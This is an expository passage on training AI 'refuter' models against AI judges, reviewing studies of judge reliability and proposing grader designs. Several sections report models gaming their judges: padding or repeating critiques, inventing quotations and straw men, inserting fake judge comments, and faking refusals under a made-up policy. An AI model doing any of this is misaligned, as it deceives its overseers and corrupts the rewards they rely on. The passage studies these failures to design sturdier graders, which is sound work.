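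Opus also explained its judgments differently from the humans. It almost always quoted a clause of the definition and suggested a refinement, and it sometimes cited authorities, as when it accepted rule-free make-believe as a game. The humans hedged more and wrote comments like "classic!" and "seems totally fine". Someone who starts from a clause and looks for a way to break it will usually find one, which may partly explain why Opus accepted so many cases. It may also have favoured the cases because another copy of the same model wrote them. Drucker and Mahowald did not have Opus rate cases by human authors, so their experiment can't separate these two possible causes.

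### Bad arguments in good prose

The dataset of Cooper and colleagues allows that comparison, since models wrote about half of its 951 rated critiques. One position in the dataset is a proposed counterexample to the principle that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

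One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because anyone can report what Aunt Dahlia believes without making a moral claim. Three expert raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 rated the critique's strength at 0.9 and its correctness at 1.0, arguing that the premise contains a hidden moral claim in the content of the belief.

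A second critique, which the raters scored between 0.95 and 1, opens with the same sentence but blames the other premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The bad critique attacks the right argument for nearly the right reason, so a judge has to work through the premises to notice the difference. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Putting worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

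*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used the dataset to test Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, as a judge. One test set contained 100 critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen gave 0.9 or higher to 29% of the 58 model-written critiques and 10% of the 42 human-written ones. Its average scores were 0.72 for the model-written critiques and 0.62 for the human-written ones, so it overrated both groups, but it overrated the model-written critiques more.

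The study suggests that Qwen may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. But the two groups also entered the dataset in different ways. Cooper and colleagues had models write many critiques, had their best judge models rate them all, and then picked by hand from those that the judges disagreed about or rated highly. The worthless model-written critiques were therefore included partly because some judge had already overrated them. This probably makes the 29% too high as a measure of how judges treat model prose in general. It may still be too low for a refuter in training, since rewards repeatedly select for critiques that the judge overrates.

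Qwen improved quickly when trained further on the expert's ratings of only a few hundred critiques. Afterwards it gave none of the 100 worthless critiques a score of 0.9 or more, and it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so Qwen had not just memorised their style. Nobody had yet trained a model to fool the improved judge, and the researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge when someone does.

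### Winning by length

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a judge on mathematics problems. In their baseline, described earlier, a model earned reward by convincing a weaker judge that its solutions were correct. Their main experiment added a critic, with the same model writing both the solution and an objection to it. The judge read both before voting on whether the final answer was correct. The solver still earned the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earned the rest.

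The critic is in nearly the same position as a refuter, because it earns more when the judge concludes that someone else's work is wrong, whether or not it is. In early runs without a length limit, its objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long texts. In their summary of the work, they add that the solver's accuracy collapsed.

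They then limited objections to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. With this limit, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The researchers also measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. It fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable with the critic. Even so, they think such training will probably produce a hacked judge unless designers restrict the players.

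The limit did not make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by late training it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded for objecting. Sometimes it found steps that the solver had really skipped. Other objections exploited vague wording, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers, and won a few votes but seldom a majority. The critic also used bold and capitals and described solutions as having a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

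The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, the judge was easily swayed, and the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The critic learned these straw-man arguments without anyone suggesting them.

Letting the solver reply helped this weak judge, whose accuracy then declined more slowly. The solver did nearly as well as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. The replies were unimpressive, since the solver also began writing in capitals and accusing the critic of bad faith.

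Another experiment shows why honest criticism is hard to train this way. Kenton and colleagues gave the program the correct answers and trained only the critic. The critic learned to tell right from wrong solutions reasonably well when its reward depended on its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct one. This was perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

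By contrast, tricks transfer easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, models that learned from the correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had trained on, and this gap was smaller for models that learned from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. Template stories like the one about the hypnotist could transfer in the same way.

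Their paper also describes another team's experiment with a different model and easier problems. There the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections and the reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the results differ partly because the other team's model could solve most of its problems at the start, leaving the critic few real errors to find.

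A model can fool a judge without being trained to. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each of ten programming problems, then chose the solution to each that a weaker judge rated highest. As the number of solutions per problem rose to 20, the judge's confidence in the chosen solutions rose and their accuracy fell. Adding a critic's objection to each solution removed this effect, but choosing the critic's most persuasive objection made almost no further difference.

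The same study found that, in one case, critics hurt their credibility by saying more. They had no private space to reason in, so they often listed several supposed flaws, concluded that these were not flaws, and only then found a real one. By that point the judge treated them as unreliable. Making many accusations therefore counts against a critic if the judge reads them all and takes the false ones into account.

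Some rewards make a critic too cautious instead. In *Critique-RL* (2025), the critic's reward depended on another model's answers before and after it read the critique, and the critic came to encourage that model to leave its answers alone.

### Volume and repetition

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers to a question, criticise both and pick the better one. They began with the problem that a model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, which also affects counterexamples. Even among strong models, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. This almost never happened in mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right answer by invalid reasoning.

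A refuter's task is more like choosing between two answers, that the definition holds or that it fails. Nearly every short definition of an everyday word is wrong, so a refuter that says "this definition fails" is nearly always right, however bad its counterexample is. A judge that already knows the definition is inadequate may then accept a bad counterexample because it agrees with the conclusion.

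Wang and colleagues tried to reward good reasons by comparing each critique with a human-written critique of the same answers. Their first reward was recall, the share of the human's points that also appear in the model's critique. The model learned to make too many points, since a long enough list will include most of what the human said. Its reward rose while its performance on separate tests fell.

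They then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own points that match the human's:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the human made three points. A critique with 30 points that includes all three has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.1, so its F1 score is 0.18. A critique with three points, two of them matching, scores 0.67. Scoring by F1 therefore removes the advantage of a long list. But after longer training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its reward rose again while its choices got worse. The comparing model probably counted each repetition as another match. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the comparing model to check for repeated points first.

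Volume would work even better in the counterexample game if the refuter could submit several cases and earn a reward when the judge accepted any of them. At a false acceptance rate of 47%, at least one of five bad cases would succeed 96% of the time if the judge's errors were independent. The true figure would be lower, because a judge that rejects one bad case about a car seller will probably reject the next. Allowing one case per attempt prevents this, but the refuter can still repeat itself across attempts. A refuter that reuses the hypnotist for every definition is doing what Wang's model did, but across many outputs, so no single comparison will catch it.

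Wang and colleagues also tested the most obvious alternative, asking a model directly whether a critique is correct. On 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels 73% of the time, and two cheaper models agreed 49% and 27% of the time. When the models instead compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is small, but the results are discouraging for the simple reward loop, where the judge is asked directly and has no human critique to compare with.

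### Judges that reason

A natural remedy is to use a judge that reasons at length before it answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary requests, such as writing an essay. The researchers treated the scores of a fairly strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to predict them. Some of these judges answered at once and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three small models to get high scores from the judges, and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b.

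Every model trained against a judge that did not reason ended up hacking it. The model's scores from its own judge rose to the maximum while its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and giving the judge a list of criteria for each request did not prevent it. With judges that reasoned at length, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also kept rising, but the researchers found when they read the outputs that the training had not succeeded.

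One of the trained models, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned a trick that appeared in all of the more than 100 outputs Liu and colleagues inspected. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then wrote a line suggesting that its answer had ended, added what looked like a reviewer's note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned this kind of essay. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, concluded that the essay was "disallowed" and that the refusal deserved the top score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn it about this pattern, but it still failed to detect it.

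The trick also worked on judges not used in training. On a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the small model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on creative writing, and ranked above several much stronger systems. It won only 39% of comparisons on harder technical requests, and the other two trained models did worse on the benchmark.

This undermines a proposal by Kenton and colleagues to use a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth in subjects without correct answers. In Liu's experiment, that judge's scores would have shown steady progress.

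Kenton's baseline models learned a similar trick on their own. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of their solutions contained comments that pretended to come from the judge or the critic. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Before training, there was little sign of which judges would fail. A judge without reasoning scored 88 out of 100 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and a smaller judge with reasoning scored 89, but models trained against them behaved very differently. A false acceptance rate measured on a fixed set of cases, like the 47% for Opus, is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge will resist hacking during training. The same caution applies to the improved Qwen judge, which rates in a single step without reasoning, like the judges that Liu and colleagues found easiest to hack.

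### From mathematics to definitions

None of these experiments trained a model to find philosophical counterexamples, and the two tasks differ in ways that matter.

A judge can check a mathematical answer by working it out itself, but to decide whether an actor playing Macbeth is lying, it has only its own sense of what counts as lying. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones in subjects without an objective answer. Their weakened judge could not check the mathematics properly, and its critic bluffed all the time, so that judge may be the better guide to what would happen in philosophy.

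A bluff in the counterexample game would probably be a claim about what people think. In the case of the used-car seller who is 60% sure that the engine is fine, the refuter could add, "Ordinary speakers and philosophers of language agree that this man is not lying." No such agreement exists, but Opus made up a similar claim itself when it accepted the make-believe case. A judge that is convinced by its own invented claims may be just as convinced by a refuter's.

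Other bluffs are easier to catch here than in mathematics. The definition is often only a sentence long, so a simple program can check whether the refuter has quoted it correctly. Length limits also do less harm. Kenton and colleagues worry that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error in a long solution, but 150 words are plenty for the actor or the sleep-talker. A case like Gettier's may need more, because the writer may have to add sentences to rule out unintended readings. A strict limit might push refuters towards incomplete cases.

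The biggest difference is how often there is a real flaw to find. In one of Kenton's experiments, the solver was instructed to give wrong answers, but after training it was about as accurate as a solver with normal instructions. The researchers think this happened because solving the problems correctly was the easier way to win. Simple definitions are also easy to refute honestly, and someone attacking "a game is an activity done for fun" hardly needs a trick. But after a few repairs, good counterexamples become scarce. In the second half of each chain, Opus accepted fewer than a third of its own attacks, and the humans would probably have accepted fewer still. Training mostly on repaired definitions would therefore give a refuter the strongest incentive to cheat, while training mostly on crude first definitions would teach it to refute claims that nobody holds.

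Kenton and colleagues could observe the reward hacking because they had the correct answers. Detecting it with definitions requires someone to read the cases. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short text, so at ten minutes each, a thousand cases would take one person about 167 hours. If two raters agreed no better than the philosophers in Drucker and Mahowald's study, they would still give different verdicts on about a third of the cases.

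## Checking each condition separately

If a judge model accepts the case of the woman at the station who gave a tourist an out-of-date train time, a developer can't tell from its yes which condition it failed to check. A grader can instead ask a separate question about each of the five conditions and combine the answers into one reward. The refuter then has to get past five checks, and the developer can see which of them let a bad case through.

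### Seven scores for one critique

Cooper and colleagues wrote a rubric, or set of scoring instructions, that works roughly this way. Their raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
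- Clarity is whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the share of the text that adds nothing, such as a complaint about ignored "nuanced complexities" that names none of them.
- Single issue is whether the critique sticks to one objection.
- Overall is a judgment of the whole, which starts from centrality times strength and then moves up or down for the rest.

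Centrality and strength measure changes in a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader is certain of a position. A centrality of 0.6 means that completely refuting the attacked claims would lower that confidence from 1 to 0.4. A strength of 0.5 means that the critique should lower it by half as much, to 0.7. The product of the two scores, 0.3, is the share of the reader's confidence that the critique removes.

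Only the product of centrality and strength is reliable. Approval voting lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Suppose a critic correctly says that it fails some criterion, but wrongly calls the criterion extremely important when it hardly matters. One rater could say that the critic attacked the central claim that approval voting is a good system, and did it no damage. Another could say that the critic refuted the marginal claim that the system meets this criterion. The first rater gives high centrality and low strength, the second does the reverse, and both products are close to 0. The raters met this ambiguity so often that they stopped trying to agree on the separate scores. For one real critique of approval voting, Emery Cooper gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave 0.34 and 0.94. Their products were 0.34 and 0.32, and both rated the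 critique 0.35 overall.

Straw men score badly under this system because raters measure strength against the claim the critic attacks, but centrality against the position the defender actually stated. The case of the woman at the station could score 1 for strength, but its centrality to the running definition is 0, so the product is 0. If a critic starts with a straw man and then addresses the real position, the straw man doesn't lower the centrality score.

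Raters normally give a direct attack on a conclusion a centrality of 1, but they give less if it shows only that the conclusion fails in special cases that aren't central. The woman who talks in her sleep is such a case for the example definition. Raters also lower strength somewhat when a minor and obvious change to the position would avoid the critique. Adding "deliberately" to the definition is such a change, so this counterexample gets lower scores for both centrality and strength.

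They make an exception for positions that propose a method, such as a technique for aligning AI systems. A critique that exposes a loophole in a method keeps its high score even if the loophole is easy to close, perhaps because people may use the method exactly as written. A definition in a tax law is similar because people may also apply it exactly as written.

When a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings gets a very low score. If the reading it refutes is much more plausible than the other, it gets an intermediate score, because the other reading still gets more weight than its probability alone would give it. This is a softer version of the supervaluation test, which rejects a case if even one admissible reading saves the definition.

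The product would make a poor reward by itself, because a critique with nine wrong objections and one decisive one gets the same product as the decisive one alone. The product is a fair measure of how seriously the critique undermines the position, but a refuter rewarded only for it would include every objection it could think of. The other scales reduce this incentive. The critique with nine wrong objections would score about 0.1 for correctness and 0 for single issue, and the rubric suggests an overall score of about 0.5 for a perfect refutation surrounded by errors and waffle.

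### How closely raters and models agree

Cooper and colleagues compare two sets of ratings by taking a weighted average of the differences between them. The overall score gets 50% of the weight, the product of centrality and strength gets 20%, clarity and correctness get 10% each, and dead weight and single issue get 5% each. The result ranges from 0 for identical ratings to 1 for the greatest possible disagreement. If the human rater found the critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score count.

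Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so the researchers measured how far everyone else's ratings were from her first ratings. GPT-5 was the best model they tested in 2025.

| Second rater | Shared critiques | Second rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

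GPT-5 was 28% to 50% further from Cooper than her colleagues were. Cooper and her colleagues worked on the project together, and the researchers acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

Even one careful person's ratings are noisy. For the 52 critiques the team later discussed, Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 away from the group's final average. She then rechecked most of them before seeing anyone else's scores, and the distance fell to 0.077. She could consult the best models' verdicts as she rechecked, but thought the second look helped much more than they did. The group's average included her own final ratings, so both of her distances are slightly too small. GPT-5's distance was 0.169.

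The raters found scores near the ends of the scale easier to defend. When two of them differed over whether a critique's strength was 0.01 or 0.1, they could usually find a definite reason. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes found no reason, even for differences approaching 0.3. This favours checking whether a case clearly passes or fails a condition over giving it a fine-grained score.

Since August 2026, the 2025 dataset has been the basis for a public ranking of models, the Conceptual Reasoning Index of Cooper and colleagues. The dataset now contains 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, and rating the critiques makes up 60% of the index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the score for this part is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Another 20% tests whether a model's answers are consistent,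 for example whether it ever considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. The last 20% is multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

The researchers estimate that a perfect judge would score only about 85 on the critiques, because the experts' ratings are noisy. It could score 100 on the other two parts, so the index's ceiling is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected models to approach the ceiling on critiques about a year later.

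A judge at that ceiling could still be a bad source of rewards. A correlation doesn't change if the judge adds 0.1 to every rating, so it can't detect a judge that is consistently too generous. It also barely changes if the judge gives high ratings to a handful of worthless critiques, and a refuter would find those in training. The judge may also have learned to rely on style. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in the dataset are mostly weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A judge that had picked up this pattern would agree well with the experts and would reward a refuter for imitating the researchers' style.

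The index's creators have also used models to grade new critiques, which is close to what a reward loop needs. One model writes a critique of a position in the dataset, and a second rates it, given the rubric and three existing critiques of the same position with their expert ratings. The researchers call these ratings fairly accurate, but nobody had trained the first model to get high ratings from the second.

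### Multiplying instead of averaging

Putting a list of criteria into one prompt is not enough, since the models in Liu's experiment still hacked judges that had such lists. A grader that checks each criterion separately also needs a rule for combining the results, and averaging them is a bad one.

| Case | Scores on the five conditions | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polished straw man | 0.1 for target, 1 for the other four | 0.82 | 0.10 |
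| An honest case with small faults | 0.8 for each | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| A very good case | 0.95 for each | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Averaging the scores ranks the straw man above the honest case, because its four perfect scores outweigh its attack on the wrong claim. But a counterexample has to meet every condition, so a clear argument against the wrong claim should still fail. Multiplying the scores ranks the three cases correctly.

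Multiplying also has a drawback. The honest case earns only 0.33, and even the very good one loses almost a quarter of its reward to shortfalls that may be just noise in the ratings. Using the lowest of the five scores as the reward would avoid this, giving 0.1, 0.8 and 0.95, but the refuter would then earn nothing extra for improving any condition except the weakest.

When the checks are yes-or-no, noise in them causes good cases to be rejected. Suppose that a case earns a reward only if it passes all five checks, and that each check has a 90% chance of passing a case that meets its condition and an 80% chance of catching one that doesn't. A good case then earns a reward 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, and a case with exactly one fault does so 0.2 × 0.9⁴ = 13% of the time. These error rates are invented, but they illustrate the tradeoff. The grader rejects two good cases in five, but good cases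 are 4.5 times as likely to earn a reward as those with one fault. When Claude Opus 4.5 gave each case a single verdict, it favoured the cases a human rater approved by a factor of only 1.9.

Repeating each check three times and taking the majority would raise its reliability from 90% to 97%, and 87% of good cases would then pass all five checks. This takes fifteen judgments per case, and it works only if the three judges make their mistakes independently. Checks are also more likely to reject some good cases than others. A reader who distrusts strange stories will keep rejecting the case of the two people who can read each other's minds, and the refuter would learn to submit only cases about actors and poker players.

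Experiments on testing code give some idea of what happens when a developer rewards conditions jointly. A test consists of an input and the output a correct program should give. It is useful if that output is right and a faulty program gives a different one. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write such tests under different rewards.

| What earned a reward | Tests with the right output | Inputs that break the faulty program | Tests that do both |
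|---|---|---|---|
| Each property separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only having both at once | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |

When the model was rewarded for each property separately, it produced more unusual inputs that often broke the program, but it couldn't work out the right output for them. When it was rewarded only for tests that both broke the program and gave the right output, it was more careful. The share of useful tests, which is what programmers care about, stayed at about 30%, but the share of wrong tests fell from 55% to 32%. That drop matters little in programming, where a computer can discard the wrong tests afterwards, but it matters more with definitions, where every bad case that the grader doesn't stop reaches a reader.

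### What a computer can check

The formal definition of a counterexample in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly why a computer can reject invalid ones. A claim says that every *x* that meets conditions H also has property P. A counterexample is an *x* for which H is true and P is false. For a program written to solve a contest problem, H is the problem's list of allowed inputs, and P is that the program answers correctly. One script checks that the input is allowed, and a known correct solution shows what the answer should be, so the grade doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

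In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them. Before scoring the tests, the grader runs them on a reference solution. It discards any test that crashes or repeats another, but if a test's expected output is wrong, it corrects the output and keeps the test. The reward is a weighted average of the share of valid tests and their success at breaking programs.

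The results depended on how the reward weighted validity against breaking programs. Wang and colleagues scored their smallest test-writing model by multiplying the accuracy of its tests by the share of deliberately altered programs that the tests caught. The score was 7.1% with equal weights and 3.9% with all the weight on breaking programs, barely above the untrained model's 3.6%. With all the weight on validity, the model wrote trivial tests. The researchers also required exactly five tests per answer, so the model couldn't submit a large number of tests or just one safe one.

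*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks for inputs that break programs written for coding contests. An attack counts only if the input obeys the problem's rules, the standard solution handles it correctly, and the target program fails. The agent supplies only the input, not the right answer, so it can't win by being wrong about what the answer should be.

CodeHacker also attacks its own checking tools before using them. It gives the script that checks inputs an illegal one, such as a list longer than the limit, to see whether the script is too loose. It then tries legal but odd inputs, such as a list with one entry, to see whether the script is too strict. The agent repairs any tool that fails, and human experts step in for fewer than 5% of problems. Experts later inspected 600 of the attacks and found all of them valid. Designers of a grader for definitions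 could test it the same way before training starts. They would try to get straw men and contradictory stories past each check, and submit sound but far-fetched cases to see which ones it wrongly rejects.

The checks themselves don't carry over so well.

| Condition | In code | For a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Right target | The computer runs the very program under attack. | A program can check the quotation, but a reader has to check that the case bears on it. |
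| Judgeable case | The input has the required format. | A reader looks for gaps and contradictions. |
| Fit with the wording | A script applies the problem's rules. | Readers apply the stated conditions. |
| Contrary verdict | A correct solution gives the answer. | Competent speakers say whether the word applies. |
| Importance | No check | No check, though a reader can write the smallest patch |

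In philosophy, only the quotation can be checked mechanically. Even in code, Sinha and colleagues had to drop 152 of their 647 problems because comparing outputs wouldn't settle them, for example when several answers were correct. Most definitions have the same problem because their words are vague.

There is no mechanical check for whether a counterexample is important, either for definitions and principles or for programs. Sinha and colleagues found 21 faulty programs whose writers had deliberately made them fail on one unlikely number, perhaps as bait for rivals who earn points by breaking others' programs. An input containing that number passes every automatic check but, like the sleep-talker case, reveals nothing about the underlying method. A human expert had to find and remove these programs by reading them.

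### Blind checks

For definitions, readers have to do the work of both the script and the correct solution, and a grader can give these two jobs to separate groups. One group sees only the case and judges whether the concept applies, for example whether an actor who announces on stage that he has done the deed is lying. The other group sees the same case and the definition's conditions, without the word "lie", and judges whether the man said something and whether he believed it was true. Both groups can also answer that the matter is unsettled or that the story leaves out something they need.

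The case is a counterexample only if the two groups' answers conflict. Neither group sees the refuter's argument or knows which answer would earn a reward. For the principle that lying is wrong, other things being equal, one group could say whether the card player who bluffed about her aces did anything wrong, and the other could say whether she lied and whether anything counted in favour of the bluff.

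The actor example passes. The example of the woman at the station fails because the two groups' answers don't conflict. Neither group sees the refuter's version of the definition, so no one has to spot a straw man. The example of the lottery winner who shouts "I don't believe it!" also fails, because the second group will say that she thinks she has won. The example of the car seller who is 60% sure about the engine splits both groups, so it earns no reward.

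Suppose each group independently misjudges one case in ten. A true counterexample succeeds only if both groups are right, which happens 81% of the time. If the definition handles a case correctly, a mistake by just one group produces a false conflict, so about 18% of such cases would earn a reward. A grader can halve that rate by making the refuter state in advance whether its case shows the definition to be too broad or too narrow, because then only one of the two possible mistakes helps the refuter.

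These percentages are assumptions, and the case for blind groups rests on argument. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from their raters, who could often tell anyway when a model had written it, and no rater saw the others' first scores. But every rater read the position and the critique together, and Drucker and Mahowald's raters saw the definition next to the case, so neither study can show the effect of separating the two texts.

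The separation is also imperfect, because anyone asked whether a man believed what he said will soon think of lying. The grader can make it harder to guess which answer matters by mixing in unrelated questions about the story, such as where the man is standing and who can hear him.

### How a refuter would attack them

The refuter still writes the story that both groups read, so it can still hide a verdict in the wording. For example, it can write that an uncle "innocently" tells his niece that the shop has run out of ice cream. The second group will say that the uncle didn't believe what he said. If the word "innocently" leads the first group to say that he wasn't lying, the two groups' answers conflict and the refuter earns its reward.

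A neutral paraphrase removes this kind of influence. Before either group sees the case, another model rewrites it as a list of plain facts: who said what to whom, and what the speaker believed and wanted. It leaves out evaluative words, the name of the concept and anything addressed to the judge. This would also remove the fake comments from judges and critics that Kenton's models learned to write, along with any polished style that makes a judge generous.

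The paraphrase can't remove a slant in the choice of facts, so the refuter can still mention that the niece is five and has been crying since breakfast. The paraphrasing model may also fill gaps in what the refuter wrote, for example by adding a rehearsal to the incomplete story about Tom and the house. Models have silently repaired gaps in medical texts, which suggests that this would happen. A second model should therefore confirm that every fact on the list appears in the original.

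Contradictory stories are a particular danger because each group needs only half of the story. In the case of Vera and the last bus, both groups could answer reasonably and still contradict each other. The grader can ask both groups whether Vera thinks the bus has gone, and reject the case if their answers differ.

Adding judges helps only against mistakes that the judges make independently. If each of five judges is wrong 20% of the time, independently, a majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, however many judges there are. Copies of one model will often make the same mistakes, and different companies' models may share some of them too, since the fake refusals in Liu's experiment also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. If every model in the first group counts all children's play as a game, as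 Opus seemed to, blindness won't help, because the mistake is about what "game" means. Only people answering the same question about a sample of the cases can reveal that mistake.

The sleep-talker case passes all of these checks, because both groups judge it correctly. The check for importance can't be blind, because writing the smallest patch for her case requires looking at the case and the definition together.

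## Letting a defender reply or repair the claim

Blind groups can confirm that the woman who talks in her sleep is a real exception to the running definition, but their answers don't show how much the exception matters. A grader can learn more by letting a defender answer, checking whether the case also defeats better-worded versions of the claim, or measuring how much of the claim has to change.

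### A right of reply

The program sends the refuter's case and the original claim to a defender model, which writes a short answer. The judge model reads all three texts, and the refuter earns its reward only if the judge finds that the case still refutes the claim.

A reply is most useful when the refuter has changed the claim. Without a reply, a judge reading about the woman who gave a tourist an out-of-date train time has to notice unaided that the definition of lying depends on what the speaker believes. A defender can write, "She believed what she said, so by my definition she wasn't lying," and the judge can check this against a one-sentence definition. The defender can expose misread words just as easily, by pointing out that the lottery winner who shouts "I don't believe it!" does think she has won, or that two miles is close for neighbours in the countryside.

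The actor playing Macbeth is still a counterexample after the defender replies. The defender's best reply is to replace "say" with "assert", but that repairs the claim, so the refuter should still get its reward.

The judge therefore has to distinguish a defence of the original claim from an unacknowledged change to it. This is harder than it sounds. The classic study of the problem is about solid shapes.

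### The cube with a hollow

*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is set in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. The class is studying polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners (V), 12 edges (E) and 6 faces (F), so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Pyramids and prisms also give 2, so the class conjectures that every polyhedron does. A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it. This solid has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

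Delta, another pupil, replies that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) explains that the monsters are objects nobody had in mind when they made the conjecture. To exclude the hollow cube, Delta redefines a polyhedron as a surface made of polygons, so Alpha's solid counts as two polyhedra, one inside the other. Alpha answers with two triangular pyramids joined along one edge, which form a single surface with a total of 3. Delta adds that exactly two polygons must meet at each edge. Alpha produces a picture-frame solid with a total of 0, and Delta adds another clause. Each time, Delta claims that "polyhedron" always had the new meaning. Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything with a total of 2, which would end the argument by making the conjecture true by definition.

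Real mathematicians behaved like this. The footnotes attribute several of Delta's moves to Ernest de Jonquières, who in 1890 rejected both the hollow cube and the picture frame as improper polyhedra. But the hollow cube was based on something real, since the mathematician who first published it had seen crystals enclosed in other, translucent crystals.

Beta prefers exception-barring, which means accepting the counterexample and narrowing the conjecture. Beta first excludes polyhedra with cavities, then those with tunnels, then those with "multiple structure" like the joined pyramids. This list may never be complete. A small cube on top of a larger one has none of these features, but its total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Beta also tries restricting the conjecture to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This is safer, but it excludes many solids that satisfy the formula, such as an L-shaped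 block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2), and it doesn't explain why the hollow cube fails.

The Teacher looks for the explanation in the argument that made the conjecture seem true:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron's surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. V − E + F should now be 1, because one face has gone.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
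3. Remove the triangles one at a time, in an order that keeps the total the same, until one is left. A triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. So the total for the whole polyhedron was 2.

Step 1 fails for the hollow cube, because cutting a face out of the outer surface leaves the inner surface closed. The Teacher makes the failed step a condition, so the conjecture now covers only polyhedra whose surface can lie flat once a face is removed. Lakatos calls this method lemma-incorporation, since a lemma is a step in a proof. The new condition excludes the hollow cube, the joined pyramids and the picture frame. The small cube on top of the large one meets this condition but fails step 2, because the top of the large cube is a ring, and a single line from a ring's inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two. The Teacher therefore makes step 2 a condition as well.

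The same method works on the running definition. One argument for it is that saying something presents it as your belief, so a person who says what they don't believe misrepresents their own mind. But the actor says his line without presenting it as his belief, so the first part of this argument is false. If we make presenting it as your belief a condition, the definition becomes "To lie is to say something, presenting it as your belief, when you don't believe it's true."

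| Response | To the hollow cube | To the actor |
|---|---|---|
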